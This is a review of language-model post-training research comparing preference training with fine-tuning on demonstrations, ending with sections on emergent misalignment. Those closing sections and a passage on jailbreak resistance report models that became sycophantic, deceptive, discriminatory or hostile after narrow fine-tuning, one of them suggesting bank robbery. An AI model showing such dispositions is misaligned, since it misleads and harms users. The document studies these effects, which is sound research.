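Several checks suggest that the result doesn't depend on one detail of the recipe:

- GPT-4o agreed with the size rule on 80.5% of the pairs, and training on its labels instead gave an average of 62.9.
- SimPO, a relative of DPO that needs no reference model, gave 62.4.
- A different starting model, OLMo-2-7B-SFT, rose from 50.0 to 55.0, against 54.8 with its own original comparisons.

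Geng and colleagues also trained Tülu by SFT on answers from Qwen models of different sizes. Tülu improved only when the model that wrote the answers was stronger than Tülu, and answers from stronger models produced larger gains. Even so, DPO with chosen answers from the 3B model beat SFT on answers from the 72B model. Tülu had already been through SFT on answers from people and from GPT-4o, so further examples may have had little to add. These experiments show that answers that are harmful as examples can still improve a model when used in comparisons, but they don't show that SFT fails when the examples are good.

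The experiments also cover a limited range of cases. None of the models trained had more than 8 billion parameters, and nearly all the comparison runs used DPO. In the two tests that used weak or self-written answers as both examples and comparisons, the 8B model gained only 0.6 and 0.4 points.

### When the direction is wrong

Geng and colleagues built 21 sets of comparisons, one for each possible pairing of seven Qwen 2.5 models, and had GPT-4o score the answers from 1 to 5. Tülu's performance generally improved as the gap between chosen and rejected answers widened, until the gap reached about 0.55 points, and then levelled off. But when the chosen answers came from the 72B model and the rejected ones from the 32B or 14B model, Tülu performed worse than it had before this training.

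In those two runs, the probabilities of both answers fell during training. This can happen because the DPO loss depends only on how the two probabilities change relative to each other. Geng and colleagues suspect that the fall is especially harmful when both answers are far better than the model's own, because training then suppresses good behaviour.

A comparison also conveys every consistent difference between the two answers, including ones the developer didn't intend. Geng and colleagues tested resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Tülu's average score on three such tests fell from 90.1 before DPO to 74.7 after training on the best small pair. Qwen 2.5 3B is easier to jailbreak than the 1.5B model, so training Tülu to favour the 3B model's answers, which improved its mathematics, may also have weakened its resistance. That can't be the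 full explanation, because the original Tülu 3 comparisons also lowered the score, to 79.1. Geng and colleagues think the prompts, which both data sets share, may be part of the cause.

### Later tests

The comparisons for Olmo 3 use the same idea, ranking a large Qwen model's answers above a tiny one's. According to Ettinger and colleagues, the large model's answers were no longer useful as demonstrations by the end of SFT, but became useful again in these pairs.

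In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) repeated the contrast between SFT and DPO on mathematical problems with Nemotron-8B, a model that reasons at length. SFT on answers from a weak model, s1-7B, made Nemotron worse, while SFT on answers from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1 made it better. With DPO, unchecked pairs that preferred s1-7B's answers to s1-3B's worked about as well as pairs that preferred a correct DeepSeek-R1 answer to an incorrect one.

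Another experiment by Lee and colleagues is harder to reconcile with the idea of a direction. They took correct and incorrect solutions from a single model and labelled them in all four possible ways, including incorrect over correct. Nemotron's mathematics score rose from about 71.1 before training to between 71.9 and 73.0 afterwards, whichever way they labelled the pairs. They conclude that the quality of the reasoning matters more than whether the final answer is right. That is plausible, since a well-reasoned solution can still contain an arithmetic mistake. But DPO on almost any pairs of this kind may also help this particular model a little, and distinguishing the two explanations would require a run with random labels.

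Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models*, extended the test to agentic search, in which a model looks up documents in several steps before it answers. SFT on answers from Qwen3-4B made the larger Qwen3-8B worse, whereas the best single set of weak comparisons improved it by about three points. However, plain DPO reduced the share of outputs in the required format, without which a search agent cannot work, from 97% to 83%. Sun and colleagues therefore switched to ORPO, which adds the SFT loss on the chosen answers to a penalty on the rejected ones. The comparisons improved the content, and using the chosen answers as demonstrations too brought the share in the required format back to 97%.

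In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026) report the least favourable results. They trained six assistants with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on an existing set of comparisons, in which the answers came from many models and a language model judged which were better. All six improved, by between 0.5 and 3.8 points on average. They then kept the prompts but replaced the answers with pairs from Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-0.6B, treating the larger model's answer as the better one. With these pairs, three assistants improved and three got worse, one of them by 3 points. Other pairs of models gave small gains at best. For OLMo2-1B-SFT, the model for which the original comparisons were made, those comparisons added 4.8 points, while the five single pairs of models lowered the average by 0.1.

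They blame style. Suppose a feature such as bullet points appears in a share $p_c$ of the larger model's answers and $p_r$ of the smaller model's. Someone who saw only this feature could guess which answer is the chosen one with a probability of

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|.$$

If the larger model uses bullet points 90% of the time and the smaller one 30%, the guess is right 80% of the time. More data from the same two models does not change this figure. DPO can then widen the margin by teaching the model to use bullet points, much as it taught Llama to write headings, without improving its answers.

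The data fit this account. The chosen answer was longer in 82% of the Qwen pairs, compared with 55% of the original comparisons. Length can't be the only cause, because pairs of OLMo 2 models also gave poor results even though their answers were almost equal in length. But those answers still differed in formatting. On mathematical problems, a simple classifier given only features such as bold text and numbered lists could largely separate the chosen answers from the rejected ones for an OLMo 2 pair, and perfectly for another pair. Curci and colleagues did not change the style of the answers to see whether results improved, so the evidence for the cause is indirect. When they mixed answers from nine models, still without a judge, the average gain rose for three of the four assistants they tested but stayed well below the gain from the original comparisons.

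Curci and colleagues' results conflict with those of Geng and colleagues, since OLMo-2-7B-SFT had gained 5 points from a single pair. The choice of models may be part of the reason. In Geng and colleagues' Qwen data, the chosen answers were slightly shorter on average than the rejected ones, so a model could not do well simply by favouring longer answers. The new results do not change the contrast with SFT, because Curci and colleagues tested two kinds of comparison and did not train on the chosen answers alone.

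The unintended differences can go beyond formatting. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that comparisons built by the same size rule can pass on a tendency to agree with the user, even when their content is neutral. Someone checking such pairs for flattery could easily find none.

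## Why can judging answers teach more than showing them?

Most of the experiments so far trained models directly on comparisons with DPO. The older method trains a reward model on the comparisons first, then uses its scores for reinforcement learning. This takes more work but usually gives better results from the same comparisons. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) ask why the extra stage helps, since it seems to add no information about people's judgements. The reward model cannot hold more of that information than the comparisons it learned from, and it may lose some. The language model's new answers add none either, because the reward model scores them without further human judgement.

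### When both routes lead to the same model

Swamy and colleagues prove that the extra stage changes nothing under ideal conditions. Their main assumption is that reward models and language models cover the same functions. For every language model $\pi$ that training could produce, there is a reward model that gives each answer the score $\log \pi(y \mid x)$, and these are the only reward models. Developers often come close to meeting this assumption because they build both from the same network.

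In the simplest case there is no reference model, and a bonus for varied answers, the entropy $H(\pi)$, replaces the KL penalty. Let $\hat r$ be the reward model with the lowest loss on the comparisons, and let $\hat\pi$ be the language model with the lowest loss when $\log \pi$ serves as the score. If training finds the exact optimum each time, then

$$\arg\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\hat r(x, y)\big] + H(\pi) \;=\; \hat\pi .$$

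Direct training and reward model training minimise the same loss over the same functions, so the learned reward $\hat r$ equals $\log \hat\pi$, where $\hat\pi$ is the directly trained policy. Reinforcement learning then makes each answer's probability proportional to $e^{\hat r}$, which is $\hat\pi$ again. For example, if direct training would give answers A, B and C probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, the reward model's scores are the logs of those numbers, and reinforcement learning turns the scores back into the same probabilities. By the same argument, RLHF and DPO produce the same policy when there is a reference model, provided that the network can represent the best solution.

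A related theorem covers demonstrations. A method called SPIN treats each demonstration as the chosen answer and one of the model's own answers as the rejected one. In a simplified, linear version of SPIN, the average update is exactly the SFT update. Pushing down the model's own answers in proportion to how often it gives them has no effect on average, because

$$\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, \nabla \log \pi(y \mid x) = \nabla \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) = \nabla 1 = 0 .$$

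A model's own answers start to help only when something separates the good ones from the bad.

### Explanations for the difference

In practice the two routes give different results. Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models, a family of open language models, on the Reddit posts and comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues collected. They used DPO on both routes to rule out the choice of algorithm as the cause of any difference. The direct route ran DPO on people's comparisons. On the longer route, the model wrote 25 summaries of each post, a reward model trained on the same comparisons ranked them, and DPO used the best and worst as a new pair.

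Both routes started from the same SFT model and took the same number of training steps. With GPT-4o as the judge, the longer route's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher, whether the models trained on all the comparisons or only a fraction of them. A round of training with the reward model also improved a model already trained with direct DPO, without new human judgements.

Swamy and colleagues went through five possible explanations:

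| Possible explanation | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| A model learns more from its own answers than from other people's | The labels on those answers come from a reward model trained on the old comparisons, so they contain no new information |
| DPO does not keep the model close enough to the reference model | Adding an explicit KL penalty to DPO closes only part of the gap, and both routes here used the same safeguard |
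| Extra pairs make the search for a good model easier, even if they are redundant | Nearly tripling the data with new prompts barely raised the win rate |
| Reward models make better use of varied data | The extra round still helped when every summary in the comparisons came from one model |
| Reward models cope better with unfamiliar answers | They were already more accurate on familiar ones |

The evidence from the new prompts is weaker than the rest, because they might have made little difference only because the original prompts had already supplied most of the benefit. Swamy and colleagues accept that several of these factors may contribute but doubt that any of them explains the whole gap.

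The last row also raises the question of why one form of judge should learn better than another from the same comparisons and the same starting model. Separate reward models ranked new comparisons similar to those in training more accurately than DPO-trained models did. The more accurate models also picked better summaries from new batches.

### The generation-verification gap

Swamy and colleagues favour an explanation based on the generation-verification gap, the difference in difficulty between producing a good answer and recognising one. One of their examples is a maze, where checking a path only requires seeing that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall. Learning to find a path takes many more examples than learning to check one, because it requires knowing which way to turn at every point.

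Neural networks, even large ones, tend to need fewer examples to learn simpler functions. If a good summary is easier to recognise than to write, a reward model should therefore be able to approximate people's judgements from fewer comparisons than a language model trained directly on them would need. Reinforcement learning then uses the reward model's scores to train a language model to write high-scoring answers, which takes computation but no more human data. The equivalence theorem still holds, but it assumes that both routes search the same set of functions. If training favours simple reward models, the route through a reward model is in effect limited to language models that are optimal for some simple reward, which is a much smaller set.

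Judging summaries seems to be easier than writing them. A reward model much smaller than the summariser picked the best of several summaries about as well as one the same size as the summariser, and a much larger one did no better.

Swamy and colleagues then tested tasks without this gap, where the longer route should lose its advantage. They first limited summaries to two words, which makes writing little harder than judging. An extra round with the reward model then raised the win rate by only about one point. They also measured quality by ROUGE-L, which counts how many words of a summary appear, in order, in a specific human-written summary. Judging by this measure requires knowing the human's summary, and anyone who knows it can copy it. The extra round did not raise the score here. A second pass of ordinary DPO raised it slightly, so there was still room to improve.

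Another prediction, that the longer route's advantage will disappear with enough comparisons, remains unconfirmed. The advantage did not shrink at any data size the researchers tried, but they suspect that even the full data set is far too small.

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) also casts doubt on one link in the explanation. DPO turns the language model into a judge, whose score for an answer is $\beta \log(\pi / \pi_{\text{ref}})$. This judge can do well even when good answers are hard to produce. Raising an answer's score does mean making the model more likely to write it, but the score measures a relative change, and a rare answer can become many times more likely and still be rare. The paper proves that a model can score every correct answer at least $\delta$ above every incorrect one while multiplying the total probability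 of correct answers by no more than $e^{\delta/\beta}$. If $\delta/\beta$ is 5, that factor is 148, so a one-in-a-trillion chance of a correct answer would rise to no more than about one in seven billion.

One test of this used Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking such a route is quick, but nobody knows a fast general method for finding one. After training on comparisons, a Pythia model with a billion parameters never produced a correct route itself, but it told correct routes from incorrect ones 99.3% of the time on new networks, compared with 98.0% for a separate reward model.

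So DPO-trained models may judge summaries less accurately for reasons other than the difficulty of writing good ones. Razin and colleagues trace the lower accuracy to a reliance on particular words, which makes these models less reliable judges of paraphrased or translated answers. That could also explain the ROUGE-L result, since relying on exact words is no disadvantage when quality is a count of exact words. Their results concern ranking, though, and do not show why the longer training route produces better text. The model that could recognise correct routes but not write them is a clear case of a generation-verification gap. Reinforcement learning would have struggled there too, because a model that never writes a correct route never earns a high score.

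### What a demonstrator doesn't know about the model

The gap should matter little for questions with answers of only a few words, such as who founded a company. For these questions, Goldberg (2023) gives a different argument in an essay on why chatbots need reinforcement learning, and credits it to a talk by John Schulman, then at OpenAI.

People who write demonstrations don't know which facts the model has already learned. If it has learned the answer, copying the demonstration trains it to use what it has learned. If it hasn't, training still pushes it towards an answer it has no basis for, and many such examples may teach it to make up plausible answers. Writing "I don't know" for difficult questions doesn't solve the problem, because the model may have learned some of those answers and would be trained to withhold them. Training one model on another's answers carries both risks, since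 the two models have learned different facts.

A judge needs to know the right answer but not what the model knows. Goldberg suggests giving a high score for a correct answer, a fairly low one for abstaining and a strongly negative one for a wrong answer. With scores of 4, 1 and −5, for example, answering scores better on average than abstaining only when the model is more than two-thirds likely to be right. Goldberg adds that a model may never say "I don't know" at first, so it may need some demonstrations of abstaining before reinforcement learning can encourage that behaviour.

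Gekhman, Yona and colleagues ran a controlled test of the argument in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024). They asked PaLM 2-S, a base model from Google, each factual question 170 times with varying prompts, and classed a fact as unknown if the model never answered correctly. They then fine-tuned the model on equal-sized sets of questions and answers with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on other questions.

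When every training example was unknown to the model, it answered 37.5% of the test questions correctly at its best point in training, and 25.8% once it had memorised all the examples. On facts that the base model had known reliably, accuracy fell from 95.6% to 55.8%. The model learned unknown facts more slowly than known ones, so stopping early avoided most of the damage. In this experiment the damage grew as the model memorised individual answers, although Goldberg had expected such memorisation to be harmless.

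Gekhman and colleagues also replaced the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know", in a data set where half of the facts were unknown. Trained on the original answers, the model answered every test question and got 43.0% right. Trained on the replacements, it answered 58.7% of the questions and got 61.8% of those right. Across all questions, wrong answers fell from 57% to about 22%, but right answers also fell, from 43% to about 36%. The model had learned to withhold some answers it could have given, as Goldberg feared. But plain SFT greatly reduced its guessing, so Goldberg's conclusion that only reinforcement learning can do this is too strong. A developer can also find out what the model knows and choose the demonstrations accordingly.

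The damage to known facts may have a different cause. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) reproduced it in other models, which lost about 15 points of accuracy on facts they had known. They then taught a model which countries invented places were in. Some places had names pieced together from real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random codes. After a million new facts, accuracy on real places had fallen by 39 points with the lifelike names and by at most 4 with the codes. If training on unknown facts taught a general habit of guessing, both kinds of name should have done similar harm. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that new facts interfere with similar old ones, so that learning that Bergadena is in Greece makes the model more likely to place Milan there too. Penalising the model for drifting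 from an earlier version of itself cut the original 15-point loss to about 2.

Testing a model's accuracy on facts it used to know does not show whether it will admit ignorance about the rest. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) tested that more directly. They split about 3,500 crowd-sourced demonstrations into separate claims and quizzed the base model, Qwen3-4B, on each one. A stronger model then rewrote each demonstration without the claims the base model could not consistently recall, or replaced it with a refusal if too little remained.

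The fine-tuned models were asked for biographies of 500 people, and their claims were checked against Wikipedia. The model trained on the original demonstrations refused 4 times, and 36% of its claims were supported. The model trained on the rewritten demonstrations refused 252 times, and 56% of its claims were supported. These figures imply that unsupported claims fell from about 9,000 to 2,000, and supported ones from about 5,100 to 2,600. The usual factuality score rose from 34.1 to 76.4, but it counts each refusal as fully accurate.

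The rewritten data contained refusals, so the model might simply have copied those. To check, Becker and colleagues built three data sets with the same prompts, each with 302 refusals and 1,777 other answers, and varied how many of the factual claims in those other answers the base model knew:

| Known claims in the training answers | Biographies refused, out of 500 | Claims with support | Number of supported claims |
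|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 51.8% | 2,679 |
| 50% | 13 | 39.5% | 4,268 |
| 0% | 4 | 39.1% | 3,680 |

All three models were trained on the same number of refusals, but only the one whose other training answers stayed within its knowledge learned to refuse often. Goldberg's argument predicts this result, and interference between similar facts does not obviously explain it. Research summarised in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) also supports this argument, finding that fine-tuned models asked a question they cannot answer imitate the replies to such questions in their training data. However, the three-way test used only one base model, and the answers made of known claims were also somewhat longer.

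Becker and colleagues also measured Olmo 3 Instruct after each stage of its training. After SFT, it refused to write 9 of the 500 biographies, and 31% of its claims were supported. After DPO, it refused 200, and 46% of its claims were supported, while the number of supported claims rose from 4,638 to 5,230. Their rewriting also reduced guessing when applied to the same base model, but the number of supported claims fell from 5,347 to 3,730. Training on comparisons thus reduced guessing without reducing the number of supported claims, although the two approaches used very different data.

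### Can an imitator surpass its demonstrators?

It might seem to follow that a model trained only on demonstrations can never do better than the best person it learned from. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, prove a version of this claim. Suppose that $k$ demonstrators are equally likely to answer any question, and write $R(q_i)$ for the average quality of demonstrator $i$'s answers. A perfect copy gives each answer with the demonstrators' average probability, so its own quality is the average of theirs:

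$$R(\pi) = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} R(q_i) \;\le\; \max_i R(q_i).$$

The proof depends on the demonstrators being equally likely to answer any question. If a doctor answers only medical questions and a lawyer only legal ones, a model that copies both will do better across the two subjects than either of them.

It also depends on the program drawing answers exactly according to the model's probabilities. Most programs have a setting called temperature that changes these probabilities. Lowering it makes probable answers even more probable, and near zero the program almost always picks the most probable next token.

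Zhang and colleagues tested the effect on chess. They trained small language models on records of Lichess games, without giving them the rules or the players' ratings. They trained one model only on games by players rated up to 1000, and another only on games by players rated up to 1300. With the temperature near zero, both models played at about a 1500 rating.

Suppose 100 players face the same position. Forty find the best move, and the other sixty are split evenly among ten different mistakes. A model that copies these frequencies finds the best move 40% of the time, but a model that always takes the most common move finds it every time. Taking the most probable move works like a majority vote, in which individual errors cancel out. The gain in Zhang and colleagues' experiment came largely from a small share of positions. Lowering the temperature raised the chance of winning by about 2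 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions.

The vote fails when people make the same mistakes. If sixty of the hundred players make the same bad move, that move wins. A third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues found that those players' moves varied less and suggest that this is why. They add that removing errors this way does not show that a model can find solutions beyond any human expert.

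A majority vote also works against a good answer that few people give. In the earlier example with three answers, a temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them. This cuts answer C from 20% to 11%, even if graders like it best.

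## Can fine-tuning on examples instil preferences after all?

Lowering the temperature favours whatever demonstrators write most often. To make SFT favour a rarer but better answer, a developer has to change the demonstrations, for example by having a judge choose them.

### Letting a judge choose the examples

Best-of-$n$ sampling fine-tunes on the best of $n$ answers, extending the earlier method of SFT on the better of two. Rejection sampling instead keeps every answer that the judge accepts. The judge can be a person, a reward model or a program that checks results.

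Take a model that gives answer A 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%, and a judge who never makes mistakes. Write $F(y)$ for the share of the model's answers that are no better than $y$, and $F^-(y)$ for the share that are worse. Answer $y$ wins if none of the $n$ answers beats it and at least one of them is $y$ itself. A model that copies the winners perfectly therefore gives it with probability

$$\pi_n(y) = F(y)^n - F^-(y)^n.$$

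If the judge ranks C first, the other 80% of the model's answers are worse, so best-of-4 raises the probability of C from 20% to $1 - 0.8^4$, or 59%.

| Filter | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Best of 4, judge ranks A over B over C | 94% | 6% | 0.2% |
| Best of 4, judge ranks C over B over A | 6% | 35% | 59% |
| Best of 16, judge ranks C over B over A | 0% | 3% | 97% |
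| Judge accepts B and C, rejects A | 0% | 60% | 40% |

Every row uses the same loss and the same model to write the answers. The two best-of-4 rows differ only in the judge's ranking, so the ranking must have entered through the filter. A second round of best-of-4, starting from the model that gives C 59% of the time, strengthens the effect. It produces exactly the best-of-16 row, using a total of eight answers per prompt instead of 16. Accepting or rejecting each answer passes on less of the ranking than picking the best one. In the last row, B and C both passed, so they keep their old ratio of three to two even if the judge rates C much higher.

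In *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, Li and Liu (2026) make the general point that the SFT loss has the same form whether people wrote the demonstrations, a checker filtered them or a stronger model produced them. They conclude that comparing SFT with reinforcement learning is ill-defined without specifying where the demonstrations came from. They also show that any set of demonstrations corresponds to a reward. Reversing the RLHF solution, as DPO does, gives an answer the score $\beta \log(q/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, where $q$ is its frequency in the data. For the best-of-4 row that favours C, with $\beta = 1$ and the unfiltered model as the reference, the scores are 1.08 for C, 0.15 for B and −2.08 for A, which matches the judge's order. SFT on filtered answers and RLHF can therefore have the same target model.

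A filter can only choose among existing answers. If the model gives an excellent answer once in a thousand attempts, a set of 16 samples will include one only 1.6% of the time. Li and Liu use the term "accessible support" for behaviours that a model can produce within a limited budget for sampling and training. By their definition, training that only makes such behaviours more frequent brings out an existing capability, whether the method is SFT or reinforcement learning. Demonstrations from a stronger model or from a long search can go further, because they may contain answers that the model would almost never have found.

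The SFT step can train a preference into a model if its examples are first filtered for that preference, but the filtering still requires judgements. Finding the best of four answers takes at least three comparisons, and SFT then discards the three losing answers, which DPO could have used as a contrast.

### A stronger teacher in place of comparisons

If another model already writes the kind of answer a judge would choose, a developer might skip the judging and train on that model's answers. *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh and colleagues, 2024) compared this approach with AI feedback, a form of preference training in which a language model labels the comparisons. Popular recipes took demonstrations from GPT-3.5 and labels from the stronger GPT-4, so the gains credited to comparisons might have come from using a better model in the second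 stage.

Sharma and colleagues used about 46,000 prompts from ShareGPT, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and trained several base models in three ways:

- SFT on GPT-3.5's answers to all the prompts.
- SFT on GPT-3.5's answers to a tenth of the prompts, then DPO on comparisons labelled by GPT-4 for the rest.
- SFT on GPT-4's answers to all the prompts.

GPT-4 then compared each model's answers to 805 new instructions with those of an older OpenAI model. Training with feedback from GPT-4 beat SFT on GPT-3.5's answers, usually clearly and sometimes by more than 10 percentage points. But SFT on GPT-4's answers matched or beat the feedback recipe for every base model. When GPT-4 supplied both the demonstrations and the comparison labels, training on the labels added little or nothing. Anthropic's Claude gave similar results in the same roles.

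The design favoured training on comparisons, which makes the result more convincing. GPT-4 used the same instructions to label the training pairs and to score the final models, so DPO trained directly for the test. A smaller experiment replaced DPO with reinforcement learning and a separate reward model. This scored at most 3.4 points higher than SFT on GPT-3.5's answers, while SFT on GPT-4's answers scored roughly 20 points higher. Sharma and colleagues suspect that their limited computing budget held reinforcement learning back.

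A simulated choice among 100 answers illustrates a possible reason. The teacher's answers rank around the 80th percentile and the student's around the 40th. The student ends up better after imitating 500,000 of the teacher's answers than after training on 500,000 correctly labelled comparisons between its own answers, because those comparisons contain hardly any good answers to reinforce. The result could reverse if the student sometimes wrote better answers than the teacher.

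Poor exploration can't be the whole explanation in the real models. Mistral 7B reached a 71.1% win rate when trained on comparisons of its own answers and 68.5% when trained on those of Llama 7B, a weaker model. Llama 7B reached 45.0% with its own answers and 47.6% with Mistral's. The win rate depended far more on which model was being trained than on which model wrote the answers.

So a model can acquire the habits that a judge favours from good examples alone. However, OpenAI had trained GPT-4 with RLHF, so GPT-4's answers already reflected many human comparisons, and SFT passed on their effect. Sharma and colleagues also warn against extending their result to human feedback, because people may recognise and prefer detailed answers that they would find too demanding to write at scale. Comparisons can also still help after SFT on strong demonstrations. Geng and colleagues later used DPO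 to improve a model that had already been through SFT on GPT-4o's answers.

### Working out a reward from demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward that would explain observed behaviour. Applied to language models, it could produce a reward model without comparisons. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), a survey, motivates this approach by noting that comparisons can be noisy and expensive, and that showing private conversations to annotators can breach confidentiality.

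The method needs an assumption that connects what people write with how good it is. The usual one is exponential choice, the model described earlier, in which a smaller $\beta$ means that quality more strongly influences what people write, relative to their habits.

Even when the habits are known, many rewards fit the same behaviour. Suppose habit alone would produce answers A, B and C equally often, but demonstrators give them 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. Rewards of 0, −0.5 and −0.9 fit these frequencies if $\beta = 1$, and rewards of 0, −5.1 and −9.2 fit them equally well if $\beta = 10$. The demonstrators may have chosen carefully among answers of similar quality, or carelessly among answers of very different quality.

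Even more reward functions fit the same behaviour when rewards are given for single tokens. For example, a reward function could give five points for opening with an apology and subtract them at the end of the answer, without changing the total reward or the best behaviour. If we assume only that demonstrators maximise their reward, a reward of zero for everything fits any behaviour.

Zeng and colleagues write inverse reinforcement learning as the SFT objective with one added constraint, that the model must be optimal for some reward. With a KL penalty and no limit on the possible rewards, this constraint rules out no models, because every model is optimal for some reward. The best model is then the same 50/30/20 copy that SFT aims for. A developer has to restrict the possible rewards to get a different result.

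Another version of the method leads to the same place. Sun (2024), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describes adversarial imitation, which trains a classifier to tell demonstrations from the model's own answers. If $D$ is the classifier's probability that an answer is a demonstration, the model receives the reward

$$\log \frac{D(x, y)}{1 - D(x, y)},$$

which for a perfect classifier equals $\log(q/\pi)$. The model learns to write answers that pass for demonstrations, the classifier learns to catch it, and the cycle repeats. Once the model matches the demonstrators, $D$ is one half everywhere and the reward is zero. The reward separates demonstrations from the model's failures to imitate them, and it says nothing about which demonstration is best. In practice a model cannot match the data exactly, and then the methods differ, because SFT minimises forward KL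 and this reward corresponds to reverse KL. Sun's notes derive these relations but report no experiments.

Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, do restrict the reward, by giving their classifier only a small set of features of each answer so that it cannot memorise the wording of individual demonstrations. They use the learned reward to pick among a model's answers and to train the model by reinforcement learning. Both uses improved models with and without prior SFT. The improvement after SFT suggests that SFT had left some useful information in the demonstrations unused. It also fits the generation-verification gap argument that a simple reward may be easier to learn than the behaviour it favours.

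*Beyond Imitation* (2025) goes further and describes SFT itself as reward learning. It proves that, under standard assumptions about text generation, the SFT loss is equivalent to one form of inverse reinforcement learning, and it recovers a reward for each token from the fine-tuned model. That reward still reflects only how often the demonstrators used each token compared with a baseline.

Inverse reinforcement learning can therefore get a ranking from demonstrations, but the ranking is only as reliable as the assumption about how people choose.

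### Narrow examples with broad effects

SFT can also change how a model behaves on prompts unrelated to the demonstrations. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The model gave harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to programming, while a model fine-tuned on secure code did not. They named this effect emergent misalignment.

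The size of the effect depends heavily on which questions are asked. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the well-known 20% rate comes from eight questions that Betley and colleagues selected afterwards because they showed interesting behaviour. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) extended the experiment to eight other fields, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics. For each field, the team generated 6,000 questions with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. GPT-4o became broadly misaligned after SFT on either kind of wrong answer, and the subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank. Training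 on correct answers to the same questions did not cause misalignment.

That control matters most for the claim about imitation because it kept the loss and the prompts the same and changed only the demonstrated answers. The model never saw a better answer beside a worse one, yet changing the answers altered its disposition in fields that the demonstrations did not cover. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers had a similar effect in OpenAI's o3-mini, so the effect is not limited to SFT.

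### How robust is emergent misalignment?

Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect of training GPT-4o on insecure code, then tested 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters. They compared each model trained on insecure code with a copy trained on secure code, to exclude damage from fine-tuning in general. Only two models became misaligned in both of two training runs, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. Three more became misaligned in only one run.

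The misalignment also appeared late. At the last checkpoint before it became detectable, the models in the affected runs had learned 93% of the coding task on average. Stopping there would have avoided the misalignment, although the model would have learned only 75% of the task in one of the seven runs and 87% in another. The models therefore did not have to become broadly misaligned to learn to write insecure code.

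*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, November 2026) found the effect more widely in a larger test. The researchers fine-tuned eight open models on 13 data sets and measured eight kinds of behaviour, including deception, flattery and discrimination, leaving out test questions from the same field as the training data. Their score is zero if fine-tuning leaves a behaviour unchanged and one if it makes the behaviour as bad as possible. Average scores ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. For 12 of the data sets, the researchers also trained models on good answers to the same prompts, and these controls scored near zero.

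Both extremes are hard to interpret. Ministral lost nearly seven points on tests of ability, so some of its bad answers may have been mistakes. The fine-tuning method left much of Qwen's unusual architecture untouched, which may explain why Qwen hardly changed. Each combination had only one training run.

Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship between misalignment and model size, unlike Schreiber and Goldstein. The choice of training data may explain part of the disagreement. On the original eight questions, their models trained on insecure code had an average misalignment rate of 0.00, so insecure code seems to be a weak trigger in open models of moderate size. Other data sets had much stronger effects. Even insecure code increased discrimination, which the original questions hardly detect.

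A misalignment rate of a few per cent is weak evidence that a model has learned to be malicious. *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) reports an experiment with two data sets of odd but harmless preferences, about aesthetics and toilet humour. After fine-tuning, 5.9% and 4.5% of the coherent answers to the original eight questions, respectively, counted as misaligned, compared with 4.0% in another study that used insecure code. So either harmless examples can produce the same disposition, or the test picks up many kinds of unusual answers.

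Reversing the effect may be harder than it first appeared. Wang and colleagues found that 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the misalignment caused by insecure code. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) at first found a similarly quick recovery in its own experiments, but traced most of it to a difference in length between the good and bad examples. When the lengths were equalised, the models cycled repeatedly between misalignment and recovery as the training data changed.

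Researchers still disagree about the cause. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, and found one associated with toxic characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that removing a small set of directions from a model's internal activity throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while adding the same directions to the original model produced misalignment. On this account, SFT brings out a character that the model had already learned to represent.

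Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute that a model switches character as a whole. They measured how far each test prompt lay from the training data in the original model's internal representation. Across 12 combinations of model and data set, prompts closer to the training data drew more harmful answers, and the rank correlation between distance and harm averaged −0.73. Models simply told to act evil showed no such pattern. Changing the format of the training data but not its content, for example by rewriting medical advice as code, reduced misalignment by about half on average.

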